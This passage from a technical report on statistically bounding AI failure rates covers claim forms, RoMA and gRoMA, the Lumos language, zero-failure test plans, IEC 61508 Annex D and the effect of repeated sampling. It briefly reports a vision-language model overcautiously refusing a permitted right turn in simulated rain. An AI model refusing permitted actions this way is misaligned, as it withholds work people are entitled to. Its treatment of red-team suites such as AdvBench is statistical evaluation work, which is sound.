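Even with all these parts in place, a claim can limit different things. Using w(x) for an input's share of use, as before, the three main forms are:

- **A limit on the average failure rate:** Σ w(x) · p(x) ≤ L.
- **A limit on the share of bad inputs:** inputs whose p(x) is above a threshold t make up no more than a share s of use.
- **A limit for each critical input:** p(x) ≤ L for every input on a named list.

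System A fails 1% of the time on every input. System B always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. With some example limits, the claims come out as follows:

| Claim | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The average failure rate is at most 2% | True | True |
| Inputs with p(x) above 10% make up at most 0.5% of use | True | False |
| p(x) is at most 2% for each of 50 named inputs | True | False if any of the 50 is a bad input |

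The share of bad inputs can distinguish the two systems if the threshold is sensible, but the average cannot. With a threshold of 0.5% instead of 10%, every input on System A would count as bad. The named list distinguishes the systems only if it includes one of System B's bad inputs, and a list of 50 inputs picked at random would include none of those inputs 61% of the time.

A limit on the share of bad inputs cannot replace a limit on the average. The limit in the table would allow an average failure rate of over 10%, because each of the remaining inputs could fail 10% of the time. Critical inputs need their own limits because they may be too rare to affect the average much. If one request in a million to a medical assistant comes from someone who has just taken an overdose, failing on every such request adds only one in a million to the assistant's average failure rate. Testers have to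 identify such inputs by analyzing the hazards, since a random sample would probably miss them.

Testers can check an average by sampling one output per input, but the other two forms generally require repeated samples from the same input. Broadwater sampled the same prompts repeatedly on four models. For each model, fewer prompts were free of failures after the repeated sampling than after three samples per prompt. Part of that drop comes from the extra attempts alone, which do not affect a claim about the share of inputs whose p(x) exceeds a fixed threshold.

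### Levy and Perl's two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl divide certification into two stages. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, meaning the variations in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise that the system must withstand. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system gets a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure probability is within the limit. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so an outsider can repeat it and confirm or overturn the certificate.

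For the test they use RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed for classifiers. A classifier gives each possible label a confidence score. Starting from one image, RoMA works as follows:

1. It makes many copies, typically 1,000, each with small random changes.
2. It runs each copy through the classifier and records the highest score given to any wrong label.
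3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again. If that fails too, it gives no result.
4. It calculates how much of the curve lies above the score that would count as a confident mistake.

In one example, the wrong-label scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point.

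RoMA can estimate the rate of rare failures without observing any because it extrapolates from the ordinary scores, so its result depends on the scores being normally distributed. Levy and Katz found that fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. Even after the transformation, RoMA gave no result for 10% to 18% of queries, depending on the experiment. The normality check is also weakest in the far tail, where the rare failures lie. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 scores from a normal distribution will rarely include one beyond 3.5.

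gRoMA extends the method from one image to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, took 100 images per category, averaged their RoMA scores and used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error. All ten categories scored above 99.5%. But gRoMA skips images that the classifier already gets wrong, and this classifier was only 93.7% accurate. The error margin was also 5%, so a score of 99.5% could not rule out a failure rate of several per cent even on the images that gRoMA did count.

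Neither tool samples repeated outputs. RoMA runs each altered input once, so it estimates an average failure rate over small variations on one image, which is a very narrow operational profile. This suits a deterministic classifier, but it would not measure how often a generative model fails on a single unchanged prompt. A free-text reply also has no second-best label whose score RoMA could record.

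Both tools exclude adversaries by design. Their random changes represent accidents, such as a scratched lens or a communication fault. An attacker would instead search for the most damaging change, so claims about attacks need other tests.

### Agreement within 1% and a target of one in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* takes aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours as its model. It cites a comparison in which RoMA's results came within 1% of exact counts as evidence that RoMA is accurate enough for critical systems.

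That evidence is far too weak for a limit of one in a billion. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA's estimates with exact failure rates, calculated by an algorithm that divides up the input space. The algorithm finished within 24 hours on only six small synthetic networks, which failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. It timed out on every aviation network tested, so there are no exact figures for checking RoMA's estimates on those. An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion. RoMA also underestimated the failure rate on four of the six networks, which an upper bound should not do. On one of them, it estimated 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%.

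The units don't match either. Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with a car's emergency braking system, but give no measurements. They compare a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour with gRoMA's estimate, which is a probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If a pedestrian were always in view, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would mean a misread image about every 9,300 hours. One misread image may not stop the car from braking, but the analysis would have to show that. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a 95% bound of about 3/n for n trials, apparently when none of them fail, so showing by direct sampling that the system meets the limit would take about three billion trials. This assumes that the testers know the operational profile exactly.

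The normality check also failed in the 2025 comparison's tests of text classifiers on typing errors. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values, but Levy and Perl accept that it cannot support a formal certificate in such cases. One of their remedies is to redefine the input domain, for example by testing changes of wording instead of typing errors. This would undermine their first stage, in which the authority chooses the domain to match real use, because users will still make typing errors.

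The division into two stages is sound and doesn't depend on RoMA. A developer could use the same procedure with independent sampled trials and a Clopper–Pearson bound, which makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

### Claims written as programs

*Lumos* is a programming language for writing claims as distributions over prompts. In one example, the programmer links related harmful questions in a network. The program picks a question at random, moves to a related one and then to another, and asks the model all three in one conversation. The conversation passes only if a judge finds all three replies safe. The code also sets the number of runs, the confidence level and the method for calculating the bounds. Anyone can therefore see what the unit is and how likely each prompt was, and can rerun the test or change one part of it.

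The authors also tested two vision-language models on simulated road scenes, with 200 samples for each claim. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain, so a claim about right turns would mean little without specifying the weather.

*Lumos* calls the result in the rain a critical safety risk, but the failures were refusals to turn. In one, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. This counts as an error under the claim's definition, though an overcautious car is usually less dangerous than one that ignores an obstacle. The braking test found a clearer danger, as the other model, LLaVA, described the road as clear when there was a barrier ahead.

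Another experiment, using a tool called Beaver, shows why a claim should state the decoding settings. Beaver calculates bounds on the failure probability for a single prompt over all of a model's possible outputs. On prompts designed to extract private email addresses, the lower and upper bounds for the small model Qwen-3 (4B) averaged 24% and 48%. Sampling one output per prompt with the default decoding settings instead gave bounds of 1% and 6%. Tools like Beaver could also help with claims about individual inputs, although the bounds would often have to be tighter than these.

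The programmer chooses the probabilities in a *Lumos* program, and the language does not require them to match real use, so someone still has to justify the operational profile.

### Who should set the limit

Levy and Perl compare choosing an acceptable failure rate to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They want public deliberation on the limits for high-risk AI, with bodies such as ISO and IEEE turning the results into standards. This will be harder than it was in aviation, because some new uses of AI have no accident record and no agreement on what is tolerable.

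According to Levy and Perl, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a process for identifying acceptable residual risk, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but neither specifies a maximum failure rate or the form the evidence must take. NIST, the US standards institute, tells organizations in its AI Risk Management Framework to define their risk tolerance but doesn't quantify it. Levy and Perl found no major framework that sets a measurable limit and a way to check it.

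The buyer can reasonably set the limit on the failure rate when failures mainly cost the buyer money, as with a poor internal search tool, but a public authority should set it when failures can injure other people. The developer should not choose the limit after seeing the results, because then any system could pass.

Before testing starts, the authority also has to set the definition of failure, the unit and the confidence level along with the limit, which is more than the two quantities in Levy and Perl's first stage. If the limit were 5%, a developer of GPT-OSS-20B could go from failing to passing, on Broadwater's estimates, just by no longer counting gibberish as a failure. Reporting failures per response instead of per conversation could have a similar effect.

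## Choosing the number of independent trials

Once a claim has a limit and a confidence level, we can calculate the number of trials needed. The calculation is simplest when the trials are independent, with a new input each time. Repeated trials on one input give less information about the average failure rate, so they need a different calculation.

### The zero-failure rule

The cheapest plan is to accept the system only if every trial passes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit L and 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a system failing at exactly the rate L would get a clean run no more than 5% of the time:

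(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L)

A system with a failure rate above L would be even less likely to pass. When L is small, ln(1 − L) is very close to −L, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3/L. This is also why the upper bound for n clean trials in the previous section is about 3/n. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits it to Clopper and Pearson and to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 applies only at 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 at 99% and 2.3 at 90%, the level used in *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a way to estimate how many records match a description.

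| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

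Extra confidence is cheap: going from 95% to 99% takes only 54% more trials. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight AI safety test suites with these requirements. Seven were large enough to support a failure rate limit of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, was too small to support 1 in 1,000. AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial prompts, has 520, so a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on one such prompt in 1,000 would still show no failures 59% of the time.

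Kaur still sees value in these suites. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing every AdvBench prompt, so a clean run is strong evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. Kaur wants laboratories to publish the bound, which would take no extra effort, instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

### Good systems that fail the test

The *consumer's risk* of a test is the chance that it accepts a system whose failure rate is above the limit, and the *producer's risk* is the chance that it rejects one that is good enough. Testing at 95% confidence keeps the consumer's risk to 5% but does not limit the producer's risk.

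Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the system's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. Its chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials is 1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵, or 26%. To pass a zero-failure test of that length 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

The remedy is to run more trials and allow some failures. If the plan allows one, the tester adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

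(1 − L)ⁿ + nL(1 − L)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 4.7/L trials. Allowing two failures takes about 6.3/L. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the plans compare as follows:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of rejecting a system 2 times better than the limit | 10 times better | 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 78% | 26% | 3% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 69% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 61% | 3% | under 0.01% |

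All three plans have the same consumer's risk, so a buyer has no reason to insist on zero failures. The developer should choose among them using a rough estimate of the system's true failure rate, perhaps from a pilot test. If that rate is half the limit, a 95% chance of passing requires about 31,400 trials, with up to 22 failures allowed.

The developer has to choose the number of trials before the test starts. Suppose the developer plans 2,995 trials with no failures, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 trials in the hope of seeing no more. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then have a 7.6% chance of acceptance instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct for this kind of extension.

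### Why the choice of bound matters

These plans are equivalent to the Clopper–Pearson method, since a system passes when its Clopper–Pearson upper bound is no higher than the limit. Other methods can give very different answers from the same data.

Hoeffding's inequality, which gRoMA used for its category scores, limits the chance that an observed average falls short of the true one by a margin ε or more. That chance is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting it to 5% gives

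n = ln 20 / (2ε²)

With a margin of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million trials, 500 times as many as the 2,995 in the zero-failure rule. The inequality assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it must cover results as variable as coin tosses. Results that nearly always pass vary much less. After 2,995 trials without a failure, Hoeffding's upper bound on the failure rate would still be 2.2%.

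Hoeffding's inequality is valid for counting rare failures, but it requires more trials than necessary. It is useful when the results aren't simply passes and failures, as with scores weighted by severity.

The normal approximation in introductory textbooks has the opposite fault. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate to get a 95% upper bound. With no failures, both the rate and the standard error are zero, so the bound is also zero. *SignalCount* rejects such an interval because it implies a certainty that the sample cannot support. With one failure in 100 trials, the normal bound is 2.6%, compared with 4.66% from Clopper–Pearson.

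This error can mislead a buyer. If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester runs 2,995 trials, the normal method's bound will fall below the true rate whenever the test shows zero or one failure. That happens 20% of the time, four times as often as the stated confidence allows. The problem is well known in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites 1997 advice that emergency physicians use exact binomial intervals or the rule of three when events are rare.

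### Several limits, or two versions

Many claims set more than one limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven kinds of critical error for software that reads financial documents, including wrong amounts, wrong identifiers and wrong currencies. One way to be 95% confident that seven upper bounds all hold is to divide the remaining 5% equally among them. Each bound then needs about 99.3% confidence, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,940 clean trials for each kind of error.

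A buyer who only wants to accept or reject the system doesn't need this correction if the system must pass all seven tests. A system that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit, so it has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. Requiring all seven passes does increase the producer's risk. If the different errors occur independently, a system whose error rates are each a tenth of the limit would fail at least one of seven zero-failure tests about 88% of the time.

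A test large enough to accept a new model can still be far too small to show that it is better than the old one. Certifying that a single version's failure rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts if none of them fail. According to Kaur, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each version.

### A million years of testing

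In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to life-critical computers such as flight controls. They took a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long testers would wait on average for its first failure:

| Units on test | Average time to the first failure |
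|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten units.

The test times in the table are too short, because waiting for one failure doesn't show that the system meets the requirement. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long, or about 342 years on 10,000 units. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli design a test to tell a good system from one that fails ten times as often, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of about 1%. Testers would have to wait for three failures, which would also take about 342 years. If they stopped at the first failure and kept the same producer's risk, they would accept the worse system more than half the time.

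Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by repairing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these estimates assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

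Many components need much looser limits. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if a part called C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the backup at 1 in 100. Engineers sometimes enter an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, then the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence, and that pair needs work more than C does. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, so a modest test can keep engineers from improving the wrong part.

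### Slow systems and parallel queries

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run each input quickly, they can compress centuries of use into a short test. The expected time to the first failure is

test time = R × K × t / P

where R is the time to test one input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the allowed probability of failure. With a test time of 0.1 seconds per input and the same one-in-a-billion requirement, the results are:

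| Inputs in service | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubted this would help much in practice. The application determines how often inputs arrive, and a flight control system needs at least ten a second. Slow systems also tend to do more work on each input, which makes each test longer. And testers have to check every answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

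Language models fit the exception better than any system Butler and Finelli considered. A reply may take 30 seconds, but thousands of copies can run at once, and each needs a share of a processor instead of a new aircraft computer. For example, a plant operator might consult an assistant once a day, with a limit of one serious failure in 100 years of use, or 36,500 consultations. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 109,000 trials without a serious failure. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, the model could produce all the replies in under an hour.

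Running queries in parallel shortens a test only when testers can run inputs much faster than users send them, so it does not help with a busy service. If a service answers a billion requests a day and one serious failure a year is acceptable, testers would need about 1.1 trillion trials without a serious failure. That is three years of the service's traffic, so the test would take three years on as much hardware as the service itself uses. For any technology, showing that failures are at least a year apart takes three years' worth of inputs.

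The cost of queries also limits the number of trials. At one cent per reply, three million trials cost $30,000, which many developers could afford, but three billion cost $30 million.

The time needed to check outputs often limits the number of trials. When Ashmore tested a control algorithm already in service, the software alone could run about a million cases a second on each processor core. Checking the answers cut this to 320. At that rate, a 32-core machine could still take only about eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests needed for a limit of one in a million at 99% confidence. Few language-model tasks have a checker like that. If a person needs a minute to judge each of the plant assistant's 109,000 replies, the work takes about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year. A model can grade faster, but its mistakes then affect the result.

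Running more copies also doesn't produce more inputs. A year of logs from the plant assistant contains only 365 requests. Suppose the assistant always fails on certain requests, which make up 1 in 1,000 of those it receives. Its failure rate is then more than 36 times the limit, but there is a 69% chance that the year's logs contain none of those requests, in which case running each logged request 300 times would not reveal the failures. The tester needs about 109,000 separate inputs and has to invent nearly all of them, and somebody has to show that they resemble the requests the assistant will get.

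### IEC 61508 Annex D

Safety engineers have used the zero-failure rule on software for years. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. Annex D of its seventh part, in the 2010 edition, applies the rule to software that already has a record of use. In place of test trials, the engineer counts failure-free demands (occasions when the software had to act) or hours of operation. The requirements rise with the *safety integrity level*, or SIL, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set out:

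| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years, so a record that long has to come from many copies in service.

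Ladkin and Littlewood warn that developers generally can't "put in the numbers" and read off a safety level, as many want to. The arithmetic applies only if the probability of failure stays constant, the record includes every failure, future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and nothing unnoticed in the environment affects the results. In one assessment, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

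*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the example of a client with 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires. An operating system carries information over from each hour to the next, so the hours are not independent trials. The natural trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown, with everything the system receives in between counting as one input. The same input will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin considers such an evaluation close to infeasible, although Annex D calls its method "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

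Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past and future inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which the normal function routinely fails. The input that switches this mode on never appears in the operating records, but it occasionally occurs in a new application and makes the software fail. A tester can tolerate some difference, because if at most a share d of future use differs from what the test covered, the failure rate can rise by at most d. But a difference of 1% would raise an upper bound of 0.1% to 1.1%, so when the limit is low, the distributions must be nearly identical.

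Engineers have also disagreed about whether the inputs must be uniformly distributed, with every possible input equally likely. exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved* says that the model behind Annex D requires this. Ladkin (2015) shows in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* that it doesn't. He imagines an urn with one ball for each past run, labelled with the input and coloured white for success or black for failure, so more common inputs have more balls. The chance of drawing a black ball at random is fixed regardless of the labels, so the same arithmetic holds for any distribution of inputs.

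Ladkin is right, and testing uniformly can be dangerous. Suppose a program fails on only one of a million possible inputs, but that input makes up 20% of use. A test with 3,000 uniformly chosen inputs would miss the failure 99.7% of the time.

Annex D may have contributed to the confusion. In an October 2022 mailing-list discussion, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, one contributor quoted two of the annex's prerequisites. The first is that test data be distributed like the demands in service, and the second is a uniform distribution over the input space. According to the discussion, nearly everyone agreed that the annex "is not enough", but there was little agreement on what to add. The third edition revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples (IEC, 2026). Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026.

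For language models, the hardest condition to meet may be that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, 2,995 trials with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Ladkin and Littlewood also restrict the method to deterministic programs that keep nothing from one run to the next, which seems to exclude sampled models. In his urn model paper, Ladkin suggests relaxing the determinism requirement by splitting a program at each random step, but the number of cases could grow very quickly. A simpler approach is to treat the seed as part of the input, along with server load where it affects rounding. The input then fully determines the model's output, and the tester draws a new prompt and a new seed for each trial.

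Trials are independent only if nothing carries over from one to the next. A language model with fixed weights meets this requirement when each trial starts with an empty conversation. If an agent keeps notes from earlier tasks, a mistake in those notes can cause several later failures, so its tasks count as independent trials only if the testers reset it before each one. The result then applies only to an agent that the operator also resets before each task in service.

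## Dividing the trials between new inputs and repeats

A tester who can make 10,000 calls to a model can run 10,000 inputs once each, 100 inputs 100 times each, or something in between. If the inputs are drawn at random from the operational profile, all of these plans give the correct average failure rate when averaged over many tests, but they differ in how far a single test's estimate is likely to be from that rate.

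### Variation between inputs and within them

Score each trial 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and write r for the average failure rate. The variance of a score (its average squared distance from r) is r(1 − r). The *law of total variance* splits this into two parts:

r(1 − r) = variance of p(x) between inputs + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) within inputs

The variance between inputs exists because some inputs fail more often than others, and the variance within inputs exists because the same input can pass on one run and fail on the next. Systems A and B both fail 1% of the time, so both have a total variance of 0.0099. On System A, p(x) is the same for every input, so all of the variance is within inputs. On System B, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so p(x)(1 − p(x)) is zero and all of the variance is between inputs.

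*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance this way for 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, gives an example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. The table task is therefore closer to System B, and the logic task is closer to System A.

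### Effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between inputs:

ρ = variance of p(x) / (r(1 − r))

It is 0 for System A and 1 for System B. It is also the correlation between the results of two runs on the same input.

Suppose a tester runs N inputs K times each. Averaging the K runs of an input divides the variance within inputs by K but leaves the variance between inputs unchanged. Averaging over N inputs then divides both parts by N:

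variance of the measured rate = r(1 − r) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) / N

With n independent trials, the variance would be r(1 − r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective sample size*:

n = NK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the *design effect*. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take it from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing all of them is less informative than interviewing the same number of strangers.

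For a budget of 10,000 calls, the effective sample sizes are:

| Inputs | Repeats of each | System A (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | System B (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |

Running each input once is never worse than the other plans, and it doesn't require knowing ρ. As an input is repeated more times, the number of independent trials it is equivalent to rises towards a limit of 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten trials, and it takes nine repeats to reach the equivalent of five.

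### Tests with repeats and no failures

Suppose 1,000 inputs pass ten times each. A tester who treats the results as 10,000 independent trials will report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if the system is like System B, the nine extra runs of each input add no information, and the correct bound is 0.3%.

The tester cannot tell which bound applies, because a test without failures gives no evidence about whether failures cluster on particular inputs. For any average failure rate, such a test is most likely when the failures are concentrated as in System B. The safe bound is therefore 3/N, however many repeats there are.

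If some trials fail, the tester can estimate ρ. Suppose the tester runs each of 1,000 inputs twice. Twenty inputs fail both times, 20 fail once and the rest pass both times. The measured failure rate is 3%, so the total variance is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. With two runs per input, the variance within inputs is half the share of inputs with mixed results, or 0.01. That leaves 0.0191 between inputs. Dividing this by the total variance gives a ρ of about 0.66, so the 2,000 runs provide as much information as about 1,200 independent trials.

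When each input is repeated only a few times, chance moves its score up or down, so the measured scores are more spread out than the true ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, subtracts this extra spread. In a comparison of two models with five answers per question, the estimated variance between questions was off by 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 questions.

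Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, recommend resampling whole inputs to get a confidence bound that allows for clustering. The tester repeatedly draws N inputs at random from those tested, allowing duplicates and keeping each input's runs together, and measures how much the average varies between draws. This method needs a fair number of failing inputs. With only a few, it is safer to apply the Clopper–Pearson method to one run per input, chosen in advance.

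### How large the correlation is in practice

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from published logs in which two Llama-3 models answered each mathematics problem 10,000 times. The school problems came from GSM8K and the competition problems from MATH.

| Problems | Model | Success rate | ρ | Limit per problem (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
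| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

For estimating a model's average accuracy on such problems, 10,000 answers to one problem were worth only about two answers to different problems.

Zhou and colleagues found even higher correlations in programming. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site that checks solutions automatically, and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, about 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. For the 14 models with comparable settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At the median ρ, 495 runs (five per problem) gave about as much information as 125 independent trials. Compared with running each problem once, unlimited repeats would have narrowed these models' confidence intervals by at most 23%.

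Wang fitted a beta distribution to how often models answered each question correctly, with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is a model's average accuracy. Bay and Yearick show that a beta distribution with parameters a and b has ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Wang's parameters sum to 1, so the fit implies a ρ of 0.5.

These figures may not carry over to a system that fails once in 1,000 trials, since every model in Bay and Yearick's table failed at least 7% of the time. The correlation also depends on the settings. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and note that variation between runs on the same input shrinks as the temperature approaches zero, so ρ approaches 1. They suggest a pilot test with two or three runs per input. In their data, such a pilot on half the problems estimated ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

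The formula for effective sample size also applies to repeated grading. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one answer by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Repeats of one input are nearly independent

When ρ is high, two runs on the same input tend to agree because they share the same p(x), not because one run influences the next. Once the input is fixed, the remaining variation should be independent from run to run. Bay and Yearick checked this with a second set of logs, in which Llama-3.2-1B answered 500 competition problems 256 times each in each of five separate sessions, at a temperature of 0.8. If something about a session had affected all of its answers, success rates on a problem would have varied between sessions more than expected by chance. The extra variation was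 tiny, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.0007.

The same 10,000 answers can therefore be worth two trials for estimating the average and nearly 10,000 for estimating p(x) on that one problem. (Majority voting over repeated answers has a different limit, which depends on the most common answer.)

Bay and Yearick measured this on one small model with one set of settings. Zhou and colleagues warn that a hosted service could break independence by reusing stored answers or by changing during the test. Even a small correlation can matter in a very long test. With a correlation of 0.0007, 3,000 repeats in one session would be worth only about 970 independent ones, so spreading them over several sessions is safer.

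### A fixed test set or the wider profile

The right calculation also depends on which inputs the claim covers. Keller and colleagues distinguish *benchmark accuracy*, which concerns only the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which concerns all similar questions. Variance between inputs adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy because the test includes every input that matters, so repeats can make the estimate as precise as the tester likes. A claim about an operational profile requires generalized accuracy, unless the test includes every input the system will receive.

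Treating all the runs as independent gives the wrong interval in both cases. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, that interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems in the test.

Some leaderboards report only the variation between reruns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 computer tasks. The benchmark's published intervals treat the tasks as fixed, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

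### When new inputs cost more than calls

So far, a new input has cost no more than a repeat. Inputs from a log may be nearly free, but a realistic medical case can take an expert an hour to write. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget:

K = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new input / cost of a call )

The cost of a call should include grading. If ρ is 0.5 and a new input costs as much as 25 calls, the best K is 5. A budget equal to the cost of 10,000 calls then buys five runs on each of 333 inputs, equivalent to 555 independent trials. The same budget could instead buy one run on each of 384 inputs, equivalent to 384 independent trials, or 100 runs on each of 80 inputs, equivalent to 158.

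The exact number of repeats matters little when inputs are expensive. Broadwater estimated that 50 responses to each of 225 prompts would cost $0.95 per model, including grading by another model, or less than a hundredth of a cent per response. At that price, if a new prompt costs a dollar and ρ is 0.75, the formula gives 63 repeats. Five repeats give 94% as many effective trials per prompt as 63 do.

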